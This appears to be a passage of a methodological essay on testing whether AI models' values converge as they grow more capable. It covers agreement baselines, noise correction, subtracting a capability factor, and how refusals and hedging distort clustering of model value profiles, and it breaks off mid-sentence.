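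The formula for expected agreement requires a correct option, but a question about values has none. The obvious substitute is each option's popularity. If a share q of respondents picks one of two options, two independent respondents will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This probability is 0.905 when 95% prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact, and 0.5 when opinion is evenly split.

The result then depends on whose answers define the baseline q. Taking q from the models' consensus profile works for finding clusters, because it shows whether two models agree more than models in general do, but it subtracts the shared agreement that a test of convergence should measure. Taking q from people's answers avoids this problem and shows whether two models agree more than two people would.

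Utility convergence does not need this particular correction. Independent profiles centred on zero have an expected correlation of zero however capable the models are.

### Convergence inside the networks

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values converge for the same reason that their internal representations do. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates the usual measures of this similarity.

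A representation is the list of numbers that a network layer produces for an input. When the lists are long and the inputs are few, some numbers in one network will match those in another by accident, so even unrelated networks get a similarity above zero. For several common measures, this chance similarity grows roughly in proportion to the list length divided by the number of inputs.

Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400, so the best match between the deeper networks will tend to be higher by chance alone.

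Gröger and colleagues measured the baseline by shuffling. They scrambled which input in one network corresponds to which input in the other, recalculated the similarity, including the search for the best layers, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceeds and rescaled the real similarity s to

max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c)).

A raw similarity of 0.30 becomes 0.22 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.07 if the threshold is 0.25. After this calibration, the convergence found by measures that compare whole representations largely disappeared. The networks still tended to agree on which inputs are the nearest neighbours of a given input, but they did not agree in the same way on how far apart those neighbours are.

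*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local and global measures in this comparison differed in more than scale. The local measure depended only on which inputs are neighbours, while the global ones also depended on exact distances or similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks share. This agreement survived calibration and generally grew with capability, as neighbourhood agreement did. When the distances also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

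Both experiments mainly compared image or video models with language models, and neither measured values. Their results leave the convergence view with a narrower basis. Networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as similar, but two networks can both represent a pay rise as similar to a lottery win and still assign different utilities to each. The effect of network width does not carry over to utility convergence, because a list of 500 utilities has the same length for every model. The problem of depth does apply when the best layer is picked for a probe.

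### Choosing sentences without a right answer

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied a choice with no correct answer. They asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking. They compared these sentences with passages that people had highlighted on a website for their own purposes.

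Two lists can overlap simply because both favour early or long sentences. The researchers therefore replaced each chosen sentence at random with one of similar position and length, calculated the overlap expected from such replacements, and subtracted it:

excess agreement = (actual overlap − expected overlap) / number of sentences chosen.

On a typical document, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each chose 14 of 70 sentences and had 8.7 in common. Sentence position and length accounted for about 5.9 of these, leaving an excess agreement of 2.8. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, but only 0.6 after the same correction. Pairs of older sentence-selection algorithms had almost no excess agreement, so using a fixed procedure does not by itself explain the models' result.

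| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 |
| Two frontier models (median) | 0.164 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o and a second run of GPT-4o | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |

Frontier models agree about four times as much as small ones, even after the correction for position and length. But the last two rows show that reliability also differs between models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models, a factor of 3.2. Self-agreement rose by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. If those two are typical of older and newer models, agreement between different models rose from 55% to 65% of self-agreement. Most of the apparent convergence would then come from models answering more consistently. Two models are too few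 for a firm estimate, but the calculation shows how much a correction for noise could change the result.

Some small models also failed at the task. Llama 3.1 8B returned the sentences in their original order on 24 of 109 documents. The correction for position keeps such lists from creating false agreement, but they still lower the average for small models, even though they give no evidence of what those models treat as important.

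The comparison with readers is less reliable than the comparison between models. The models all had the same instruction, while the readers had none. When readers highlighted more than a fifth of a document, as they often did, the researchers kept a random selection of their highlights, but they kept each model's top choices. Treating the models' choices the same way halved the gap between models and readers. Judging which sentences matter in an article is also at most distantly related to judging what matters morally.

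### The test that would decide

To find out whether values converge, researchers need to measure each model's utilities at least twice, with different wordings. They should ask every question with the options in both orders and report how often a model gives the same letter both times. The correlation between a model's two sets of utilities gives its reliability. To compare two models, researchers should take one model's utilities from the first set of wordings and the other's from the second, so that errors caused by the same phrase do not count as agreement. They can then correct the correlations between models for noise, leaving out models whose reliability is not clearly above zero.

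The table shows possible results for three imaginary populations. Reliability is 0.9 for both weak and strong models, except in the first population, where weak models have a reliability of 0.3.

| Population | Correlation | Two weak models | One weak, one strong | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models have similar values, but weak ones answer erratically | Raw | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
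| | Corrected | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weak models have stable values that differ from one another | Raw | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| | Corrected | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Weak models share values that differ from those of strong models | Raw | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| | Corrected | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The raw correlations are identical in the first two populations, although values converge with capability only in the second. The two populations therefore cannot be distinguished from raw similarities, however many models are included. Subtracting the similarity predicted from a capability score would not help either, because reliability and real convergence would both rise with capability.

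The outcomes should be ones people disagree about. The correction doesn't remove response bias that recurs across wordings, so researchers would need to pair options that look equally desirable before interpreting a rise in the corrected correlations as convergence of values.

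## What removing a general capability factor does to the groups

Correcting for noise doesn't remove differences that recur each time the test is repeated. If strong models reliably answer one way and weak models another, a dendrogram will separate strong from weak, whatever values their developers aimed at. Researchers can estimate how each answer changes with capability, subtract that effect and rebuild the dendrogram. In a simple example, this reveals groups by developer that don't appear in the raw profiles, but it can also erase real differences in values. No published study appears to do this to value profiles before clustering, so the evidence on what would happen is indirect.

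### How researchers build a capability score

Any single benchmark measures a particular skill as well as general capability, so researchers usually combine several. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense to find out whether tests presented as measures of AI safety mostly measure capability.

They began with a table that had one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum

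capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

varies most between models. Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark, z₂ its result on the second, and so on. This sum is the first principal component. If all the benchmarks rise and fall together, the weights are similar and the score is close to an ordinary average. The scores that Ren and colleagues list for chat models run from −7.56 (Qwen 1.5 0.5B) to 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B). Such a number has meaning only relative to the other models in the table.

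The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. These percentages largely restate how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b.

The 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average among chat models. With that average, the first component would explain about 70% of the variance, almost exactly the reported figure. A large first component therefore means that models good at one test tend to be good at the others, but it is not evidence that a single ability inside the models causes this.

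Ren and colleagues then correlated the capability score with the safety tests. Two of these tests measure how much people, or an AI judge standing in for them, like a model's answers. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests conversation, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes. A value profile based on such ratings would lose much of its variation if researchers subtracted capability. Mazeika co-authored *Safetywashing*, but the later work on utility convergence correlates utilities with MMLU without subtracting capability from them.

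### How much a single factor explains

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) used factor analysis on the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.76 with it. *One Capability or Many?* reports 79.4% for the first principal component across 96 model configurations (a model counts more than once if it has several reasoning settings). The two percentages are not quite the same quantity, because factor analysis models only the variation that benchmarks share, while a principal component also absorbs some variation specific to single benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* also compared its result with random tables of the same size, and only the first dimension was larger than chance would produce.

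The factor does not depend on post-training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 base models from 21 families.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports a lower figure, with the first component capturing about half the variance. Epoch filled many gaps in its table with estimates from similar entries, which may partly explain the lower figure. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the following six months, and 64% among those released after models trained to reason step by step arrived in September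 2024. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialized, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recall.

The last figure, 64%, is based on only four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance, so 64% is consistent with either a weakened factor or no factor at all. Krakauer also warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The larger samples from 2026 show little sign of a collapse, since one factor still explains at least three quarters of their variance.

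Part of the general capability factor may reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task's score from model size. When the predictions were subtracted from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that do better than their size predicts on one task therefore still tend to do so on others.

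Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so *One Capability or Many?* used release date instead. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Subtracting the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. With each base model counted only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

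Capability's link with release date matters for values because developers changed their post-training over the same years. If newer models are more capable and trained under newer rules, a regression on capability will also remove the effect of those rules. Epoch AI warns of a related problem in its own data, where the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years makes benchmarks look more strongly correlated than they are among current models.

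### Subtracting capability from the answers

Once each model has a capability score, residualizing takes three steps:

1. For each value question j, fit a straight line across the models, xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼcᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is model i's answer and cᵢ its capability score.
2. Keep the residual eᵢⱼ, the part of the answer that capability does not predict.
3. Calculate the distances between the models' lists of residuals, and cluster again.

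Suppose that two developers, A and B, each have a weak, a medium and a strong model. Capability c is −1, 0 or 1, and d is +1 for developer A and −1 for developer B. The models' answers to two questions are

item 1 = 2c + 0.5d and item 2 = 2c − 0.5d.

Capability therefore raises both answers, while the developer pushes them in opposite directions.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Residual 1 | Residual 2 |
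|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A, medium | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A, strong | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, weak | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, medium | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, strong | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The example uses straight-line distance because a correlation over two questions can only be 1 or −1. In the raw answers, models of equal capability from different developers are 1.41 apart, while models from the same developer that differ by one capability step are 2.83 apart. The tree therefore joins weak with weak, medium with medium and strong with strong, and the developers seem not to matter. Regressing the answers on capability gives a slope of 2 for both questions. Subtracting the fitted effect of capability leaves models from the same developer at distance 0 and models from different developers still 1.41 apart, so the tree now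 has one cluster per developer.

Partial correlation applies the same idea to two questions at a time. It estimates how closely the answers to questions x and y go together across models when capability is held constant:

r(x, y given c) = (r(x,y) − r(x,c) · r(y,c)) / √((1 − r(x,c)²)(1 − r(y,c)²)).

In the example, the two items correlate at 0.8286, and each correlates with capability at 0.9562. The partial correlation is (0.8286 − 0.9143) / (1 − 0.9143) = −1. The two answers seem to express a single attitude, but they are perfectly negatively correlated once capability is held constant. Partial correlations can show which values belong together, but building a tree of models requires the residuals themselves, because the tree compares models rather than questions.

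### When developers differ in capability

The method works in the example because each developer has a model at every capability level. If B had only weak models (c = −1) and A only strong ones (c = 1), capability and developer would always change together. The regression would then attribute the whole difference to capability, with slopes of 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 2. Every residual would be zero, so the corrected profiles would be identical even though the developers' values still differ as before.

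Partial overlap can be worse, because it can create a false cluster. Suppose B has a weak and a medium model, and A has a medium and a strong one. The slopes are again 2.5 and 1.5. The residuals of B's weak model and A's strong model are both (0, 0), while those of the two medium models are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The new tree therefore joins B's weak model and A's strong model first, although their raw answers are the furthest apart in the sample.

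Researchers can avoid this by estimating the slope only from differences between models from the same developer. B's answer to item 1 rises from −2.5 to −0.5 between its weak and medium models, and A's rises from 0.5 to 2.5 between its medium and strong models, so both give the correct slope of 2. Subtracting 2c from each answer restores one cluster per developer. This method requires at least some developers to have models of different capability, so it does not help when each contributes only one, as in several of the samples researchers have used to compare developers' values. It also assumes that capability has the same effect at every developer.

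### Removing the consensus is a different operation

Subtracting the consensus profile removes whatever models have in common, whether or not capability causes it. If both weak and strong models prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact, the consensus profile contains that preference even though capability doesn't predict it. If strong models answer "yes" to a question and weak ones answer "no", the average is neutral, and subtracting it leaves the gap between them unchanged.

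The effect on a tree depends on how researchers measure distance. Subtracting the same profile from every model never changes the straight-line distances between them, so the first tree in the two-developer example would stay the same. But it can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose the consensus on four questions is (3, 1, −1, −3), and two models depart from it by (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and by the opposite amounts. Subtracting the consensus changes their correlation from 0.90 to −1.

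This step always produces some negative correlation, because departures from an average add up to zero. If n models depart from the consensus by equal amounts, the average correlation between them is exactly −1/(n − 1), or about −0.05 for 20 models. The remaining correlations show which models are relatively close, but not how much the models agree overall.

The standard regression removes the consensus along with the effect of capability. When capability scores are centered on their mean, aⱼ is the average answer to question j, and the residuals exclude it. Researchers who want to correct for capability and still measure agreement should subtract only bⱼcᵢ and keep aⱼ.

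A third operation is to drop the first principal component of the value scores themselves. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, models that judged disloyalty harshly also tended to judge disrespect for authority and violations of purity harshly. Judgments about care also correlated with those about authority and purity, which the paper attributes to developers' shared concern about toxic output. The first component of such data might reflect general strictness. Capability may influence strictness, but a strict moral outlook is also a value, and dropping the component would remove it whatever its cause.

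### What the closest studies found

*One Capability or Many?* and Kearns's work remove the effect of release date or model size from benchmark scores. Studies that compare models' values generally don't remove the effect of capability. Zhang and colleagues' sample of 106 models is the most suitable for this correction, but they interpret the tight cluster of advanced models as a direct result of how developers align them, without first correcting for capability.

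The published figures allow a rough check of whether capability explains how widely a model's answers spread when it responds to the same questions many times. The spread was 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. The OpenAI models have similar spreads despite large differences in capability, which suggests that capability is not the main cause of the gap between the two companies. But both Claude models are more capable than all three OpenAI models, so the comparison does not rule capability out. The spread also measures how consistent the answers are, not which values they express.

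*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) offers similar informal evidence. In the pairs it compares, models from the same developer express more similar values than models from different developers, despite differences in size and capability.

The closest precedent for removing shared tendencies is *The One-Word Census*, which compares one-word answers from 105 models. Two models can match only because both often avoid the most popular answer. When the analysis adjusted for how often each model does this, 515 of the 5,460 pairs were still unusually similar. No pair was unusually similar once the analysis also adjusted for how rare each model's answers tend to be when it avoids the most popular one.

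Model families were still detectable when the analysis pooled the pairs. Of 93 models with at least one relative in the sample, 56 had a relative as their nearest neighbour. The two tendencies alone would produce about 43, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If value profiles behave similarly, researchers may find a real effect of model family in a corrected tree even though no single branch is reliable. However, neither tendency is the same as capability, and a one-word answer need not express a value.

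In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models each produced scores for 160 combinations of moral acts, and the scores of two models correlated at 0.939 on average. The paper then predicted each model's score for a combination from the sum of that model's scores for the separate acts. The residuals still correlated at 0.565, so the models share more than a ranking of single acts. They also tend to depart from simple addition on the same combinations. The result does not show how much of the agreement comes from capability, because this regression runs across questions within one model, while a capability correction runs across models within one question.

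Benchmark scores provide the best evidence that models still differ by developer after researchers factor out general capability. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component is by construction uncorrelated with the first, which reflects general capability. Models score higher on the second component if they are relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI considers this consistent with Anthropic's focus on coding agents, but the component was only borderline significant. A developer that emphasises particular skills could also train for particular values, but this analysis doesn't measure values.

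### Removing capability can remove values

Capability may itself change a model's values. Suppose a dilemma depends on a consequence that weak models miss, while strong models identify it and give similar answers because they give it weight. Regressing out capability would remove this agreement, even though it reflects a value the strong models hold.

Regressing out capability can't test whether values converge as models improve, because it is designed to remove patterns that follow capability, and convergence is one of them. If models still cluster by developer afterwards, capable models may nonetheless have come to share many values, with developers' choices adding smaller differences. If they don't cluster this way, that is only weak evidence for convergence, because the regression may have removed the developers' effect along with capability.

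A narrower correction would lose less. Researchers could ask factual questions about each dilemma, such as who would be harmed by each option, and subtract only the effect of misunderstanding the dilemma. If a strong and a weak model both understood it, any difference between their answers would remain. The same regression can also include a second variable, such as refusal rate.

The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the capability score. Ruan and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Subtracting a score that includes a truthfulness test from a profile that measures honesty removes part of what the researchers want to compare.

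### How much to subtract

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *SKILLEVAL* that more thorough controls are not always better when they checked their measure of skills. They estimated how well 3,811 models had mastered 100 skills, such as the combinatorics of dice rolls, and tested whether mastery of a skill predicted accuracy on new questions that require it. Differences in general ability would produce this correlation even if the estimates contained nothing specific to the skill, so the team calculated partial correlations holding overall accuracy constant.

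| Held constant | Average partial correlation | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not given |

For the last column, the researchers shuffled which new questions belonged to which skill within each benchmark, so each skill kept the same number of questions from each source. This gave 0.22, so well over half of the 0.35 could arise without any match between a skill and its questions. Controlling for one overall score had left differences between benchmarks in the data, and controlling for all five accuracies removed them. With 38 controls, hardly any signal remained, because the subtasks and the skills measure much the same things.

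A comparison with zero would have been misleading here, and it would also be misleading for residualized value profiles. Researchers could instead shuffle the developers' names among models of similar capability, recalculate how closely models with the same name resemble each other, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled names rarely produced as much similarity as the real ones, that would be evidence that the developer has an effect.

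Subtracting the capability factor also increases the share of noise in the answers. Suppose capability accounts for 80% of the variance in the answers to a question, the developer for 10% and noise for 10%, so the answers have a reliability of 0.9. A perfect correction leaves equal parts developer variance and noise, which lowers the reliability to 0.5. The noise then weakens correlations and can hide real clusters. This is most likely on questions that capability predicts well, which are also the questions the correction changes most.

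### Small samples and related models

A sample of seven models can easily produce a strong correlation by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether safety benchmarks for AI agents can replace one another. Two of its measures are how often a model correctly identifies a harmless record of an agent's actions as harmless, and how little of a harmful task the model carries out when it acts as an agent itself. Across the first seven models, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.64, which would suggest that models that do less harm also more often mistake harmless records for harmful ones. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

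The researchers then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what unrelated rankings of seven models would produce. A regression on capability can also fit by chance when there are few models. Even if the answers to a value question are unrelated to capability, a fitted line will on average account for 1/(n − 1) of their variance, where n is the number of models. That is 17% with seven models, 5% with 21, and 1% with the 106 models of Zhang and colleagues.

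Small samples also make it hard to conclude that no association remains after correcting for capability. Wang, Han and colleagues used a rank version of partial correlation. They converted all scores to ranks, regressed the ranks of two measures on the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals. Their capability score combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This score correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. After they controlled for it, none of three safety scores correlated significantly with success. But with about 20 models, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it may have missed considerable associations.

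Models from one developer may share training data, methods or even a base model, so they are not independent evidence. Six of the 22 models in the audit came from OpenAI. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. To account for this dependence, Wang, Han and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models. Their strongest result after the capability correction was a correlation of 0.72 between avoiding harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Resampling developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for this correlation. A study of values could also resample developers and report how often each branch of the corrected tree reappears.

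### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling. Krakauer treats scores above 90% as too high to distinguish between models, and estimates that MMLU levels off at about 94%. If a capability score relies on saturated tests, correcting for capability stops working among the most capable models, which are the ones at issue in the debate about shared values.

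In the two-developer example, suppose the benchmarks can't separate the medium models from the strong ones, so both score 0.5 on capability while the weak models keep −1. The regression still finds slopes of 2, but it subtracts the same amount from the medium and strong models. Each developer's medium and strong models therefore remain 2.83 apart, as in the raw answers. Each is 1.41 from the other developer's model at the same level and 1.41 from its own developer's weak model. Because of these ties, the tree no longer has a clear cluster for each developer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the developers' values do not differ.

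Researchers can avoid this by using newer tests or by putting many tests on one scale. Epoch AI does the second with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks of different difficulty. It fits a curve for each benchmark relating a model's index to its expected score, so models remain comparable after a single benchmark has saturated.

Removing a capability factor also doesn't guarantee that the groups are equally capable. For example, *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) sorts about 9,700 football players into two groups after dropping the first principal component of their ratings. One group is strong in defence and the other in attack, but their average overall ratings still differ, at 64.3 and 69.0. A gap can remain because the first component is not identical to the overall rating, and dropping it removes only linear relationships. Researchers who cluster value profiles after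 removing a capability factor should therefore check each cluster's average capability.

### Comparing models of equal capability

Researchers can instead use matching, which compares models from different developers that have almost the same capability score. Unlike fitting a line, matching doesn't assume that answers change linearly with capability, and it doesn't use models far from the range of interest. *One Capability or Many?* recommends a simple version for buyers, comparing only models released at about the same time. Matching on size or computing power would work less well, because Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability.

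Showing that models group by developer also requires pairs from the same developer, but companies seldom offer two distinct models of equal capability. Researchers can instead compare same-developer pairs with different-developer pairs that have the same gap in capability. In the two-developer example, two models one step apart have a squared distance of 8 if they share a developer and 10 if they don't. At two steps, the squared distances are 32 and 34. The difference is 2 at every gap, which is the squared distance between the two developers' residuals, so the comparison recovers the developers' effect without regression.

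Matching also makes a lack of overlap obvious. If one developer has only weak models and the other only strong ones, there are no equally capable models from different developers to pair. Regression on the same data still gives every model a residual, but the residuals are all zero, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the developers' values are the same.

Matching shrinks the sample, which makes chance results more likely. Noise in the capability score affects both methods. If the score has a reliability of 0.8, a regression underestimates the slope by a fifth and leaves that part of capability's effect in the profiles. With matching, if A's models are stronger on average than B's, an A model is probably more capable than a B model with the same score, because the A model is more likely to have scored below its true level and the B model above its own.

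Researchers could combine the two methods by estimating the slopes within developers on a large sample, then checking the resulting clusters on the available matched pairs. If models from the same developer are closer after the regression but no closer than other pairs with the same capability gap, the regression probably created the clusters.

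## How refusals, hedging and answer length change the groups

Suppose researchers ask three models ten yes/no questions and score "yes" as +1, "no" as −1 and a refusal as 0. Model A answers all ten. Model B refuses eight and agrees with A on the other two. Model D refuses the same eight as B and gives the opposite answers to the other two. The researchers measure the distance between two models by adding up the differences between their scores. B differs from A by 1 on each of the eight questions B refuses, so their distance is 8. B differs from D by 2 on each of the two questions they answer, so their distance is 4. A tree built from these distances joins B with D before A, even though B agrees with A on both questions it answers and disagrees with D on both.

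| How researchers treat a refusal | A and B | B and D | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| As neutral (summed differences) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| As a category of its own (number of questions with different responses) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| As missing (summed differences over the two remaining questions) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Scoring a refusal as neutral treats the model as standing halfway between the two sides. Giving refusals a separate category avoids that assumption, but it counts every shared refusal as full agreement, which groups B even more closely with D. Leaving out the refused questions groups B with A, but it leaves only two answers from each of the three models to compare. Two models that chose sides at random would agree on both questions a quarter of the time.

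Pearson correlation reduces the problem without removing it. If each model gives as many +1s as −1s, B and D correlate at −1 and A and B at 0.45, so B joins A even with refusals scored as 0. But the correlation still depends on who refuses what. Take two models that give balanced answers and agree wherever both answer. If they answer n₁ and n₂ questions, with a balanced set of n₁₂ in common, their correlation is

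r = n₁₂ / √(n₁n₂).

Suppose two such models each refuse ten questions on a test of 20. They will correlate at 1 if they refuse the same ten and at 0 if they refuse different ones, even though they don't disagree about anything in either case.

### Real refusal rates

Refusal rates as high as B's are common on contested subjects. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their political views to six AI systems in conversation and then asked a test question, such as whether abortion should be legal. GPT-5.5 declined to take a position on abortion in 7% of its replies, and the other five systems declined in 76% to 100%. Two judge models rated the remaining answers on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

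When Grok 4.3 and Mistral Small 3.2 answered strongly conservative users, their averages were 0.07 and 6.65. If researchers score refusals at 5 and apply each system's overall refusal rate (85% and 78%), those averages become about 4.3 and 5.4. The gap between them shrinks from 6.6 points to 1.1, and both systems look moderate, as does Gemma 4, which refused every time. Timoneda points out that an average of 5 can also come from a system that gives everyone a balanced answer, or from one that agrees with whoever is asking.

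These rates depend on what researchers count as a refusal. Timoneda counts replies that set out both sides without endorsing either as refusals, but treats "I think both sides have real merit" as a position. Researchers who count only explicit refusals would find far fewer and would probably score many of the same replies as neutral answers.

Treating refusals as missing underrepresents some subjects, because models refuse them much more than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to a European survey and leaves out every question that at least one model refused completely. Two of these were the questions that people skipped most often: where they place themselves on the left–right scale (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). A tree based on the remaining questions gives little information about the subjects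 on which models may differ most.

Researchers can drop models instead of questions. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models and excluded any model missing more than 10% of its answers in any condition. In two of the experiments, only four models remained in the main comparison with people. Claude 4.5 Haiku was excluded from all four experiments. A tree built this way would leave out the models that refuse most.

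A separate category for replies without a usable answer keeps every model and every question, but it can combine replies that have little in common. In *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating to only 59% of one set of prompts. Most of its other replies were overviews of the issue that never gave a rating, and raising the length limit tenfold did not help. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) found that some replies stopped mid-answer because the model's hidden reasoning had used up the length allowance, and that a higher limit fixed this. If researchers put evasive overviews, truncated answers and flat refusals in one category, they will count models that gave these different replies as agreeing.

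### Whether a model answers and which way it leans

Researchers can analyse refusals separately from answers instead of forcing both onto the same scale. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* using item response theory, a family of statistical models that places respondents and questions on a common scale. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social policy and collected open-ended replies. Another language model then sorted each reply into one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

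The first stage estimates whether a model avoids statement i:

P(avoids i) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid such statements, βᵢ is the tendency at which it would avoid statement i half the time, and αᵢ sets how sharply the statement separates evasive models from forthcoming ones. With α = 2 and β = 0, a model with θ = 1 avoids the statement 88% of the time, and one with θ = −1 avoids it 12% of the time. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but that would produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.)

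The second stage uses only the replies that take a side. It fits the same kind of curve to each step from one degree of agreement to the next, and estimates a separate θ for how far left or right the model leans. In the ten-question example, the first stage would group B with D, because they refuse the same questions, and the second would group B with A. Researchers could then draw a tree for each kind of similarity instead of one tree that mixes them.

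Wachter and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, along with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each that they had trained.

| Version | Replies that avoid a position (GPT-3.5) | Replies that avoid a position (Llama 3.2 1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Without political training | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Left-leaning | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Right-leaning | 1.66% | 12.56% |

The researchers conclude that off-the-shelf models, GPT-3.5 in particular, are far less biased than earlier work claimed. The avoidance rates support the narrower claim that these two models seldom took a side when the format let them avoid it. GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements per round, so its estimated lean is based on a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

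The panel is also limited to two old models and their offshoots, and the 105 replies that each gave to a statement are not independent respondents. None of the six models both leans strongly and refuses often, so the panel cannot show whether frequent refusals hide a strong lean. Wachter and colleagues describe the work as a pilot. Their method of separating avoidance from lean would be more informative with a panel of current models from many developers.

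### What the missing answers could have been

Researchers can also calculate worst-case bounds on the effect of refusals. They replace every refusal with the answer that would weaken their finding most, then redo the analysis with the answer that would strengthen it most.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues calculated such bounds for a test of whether models adapt to their users. They asked the models survey questions about ten political topics, each time with a short biography of the user, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. They then measured the gap between the average answers to liberal and conservative users. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the questions when the user was conservative and 16.2% when the user was liberal, and it still refused some when asked again.

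A simplified case with similar numbers shows how the bounds work. Suppose a model answers liberal users 90% of the time, with an average of 4.0, and conservative users 80% of the time, with an average of 3.4. Among the answers it gives, the gap is 0.6. If every missing answer to a liberal were a 1 and every missing answer to a conservative a 5, the averages would be 3.70 and 3.72, and the gap would be −0.02. With the opposite assumption it would be 1.18. Since a missing answer can lie anywhere on a range of 4 points, the width of the bounds is

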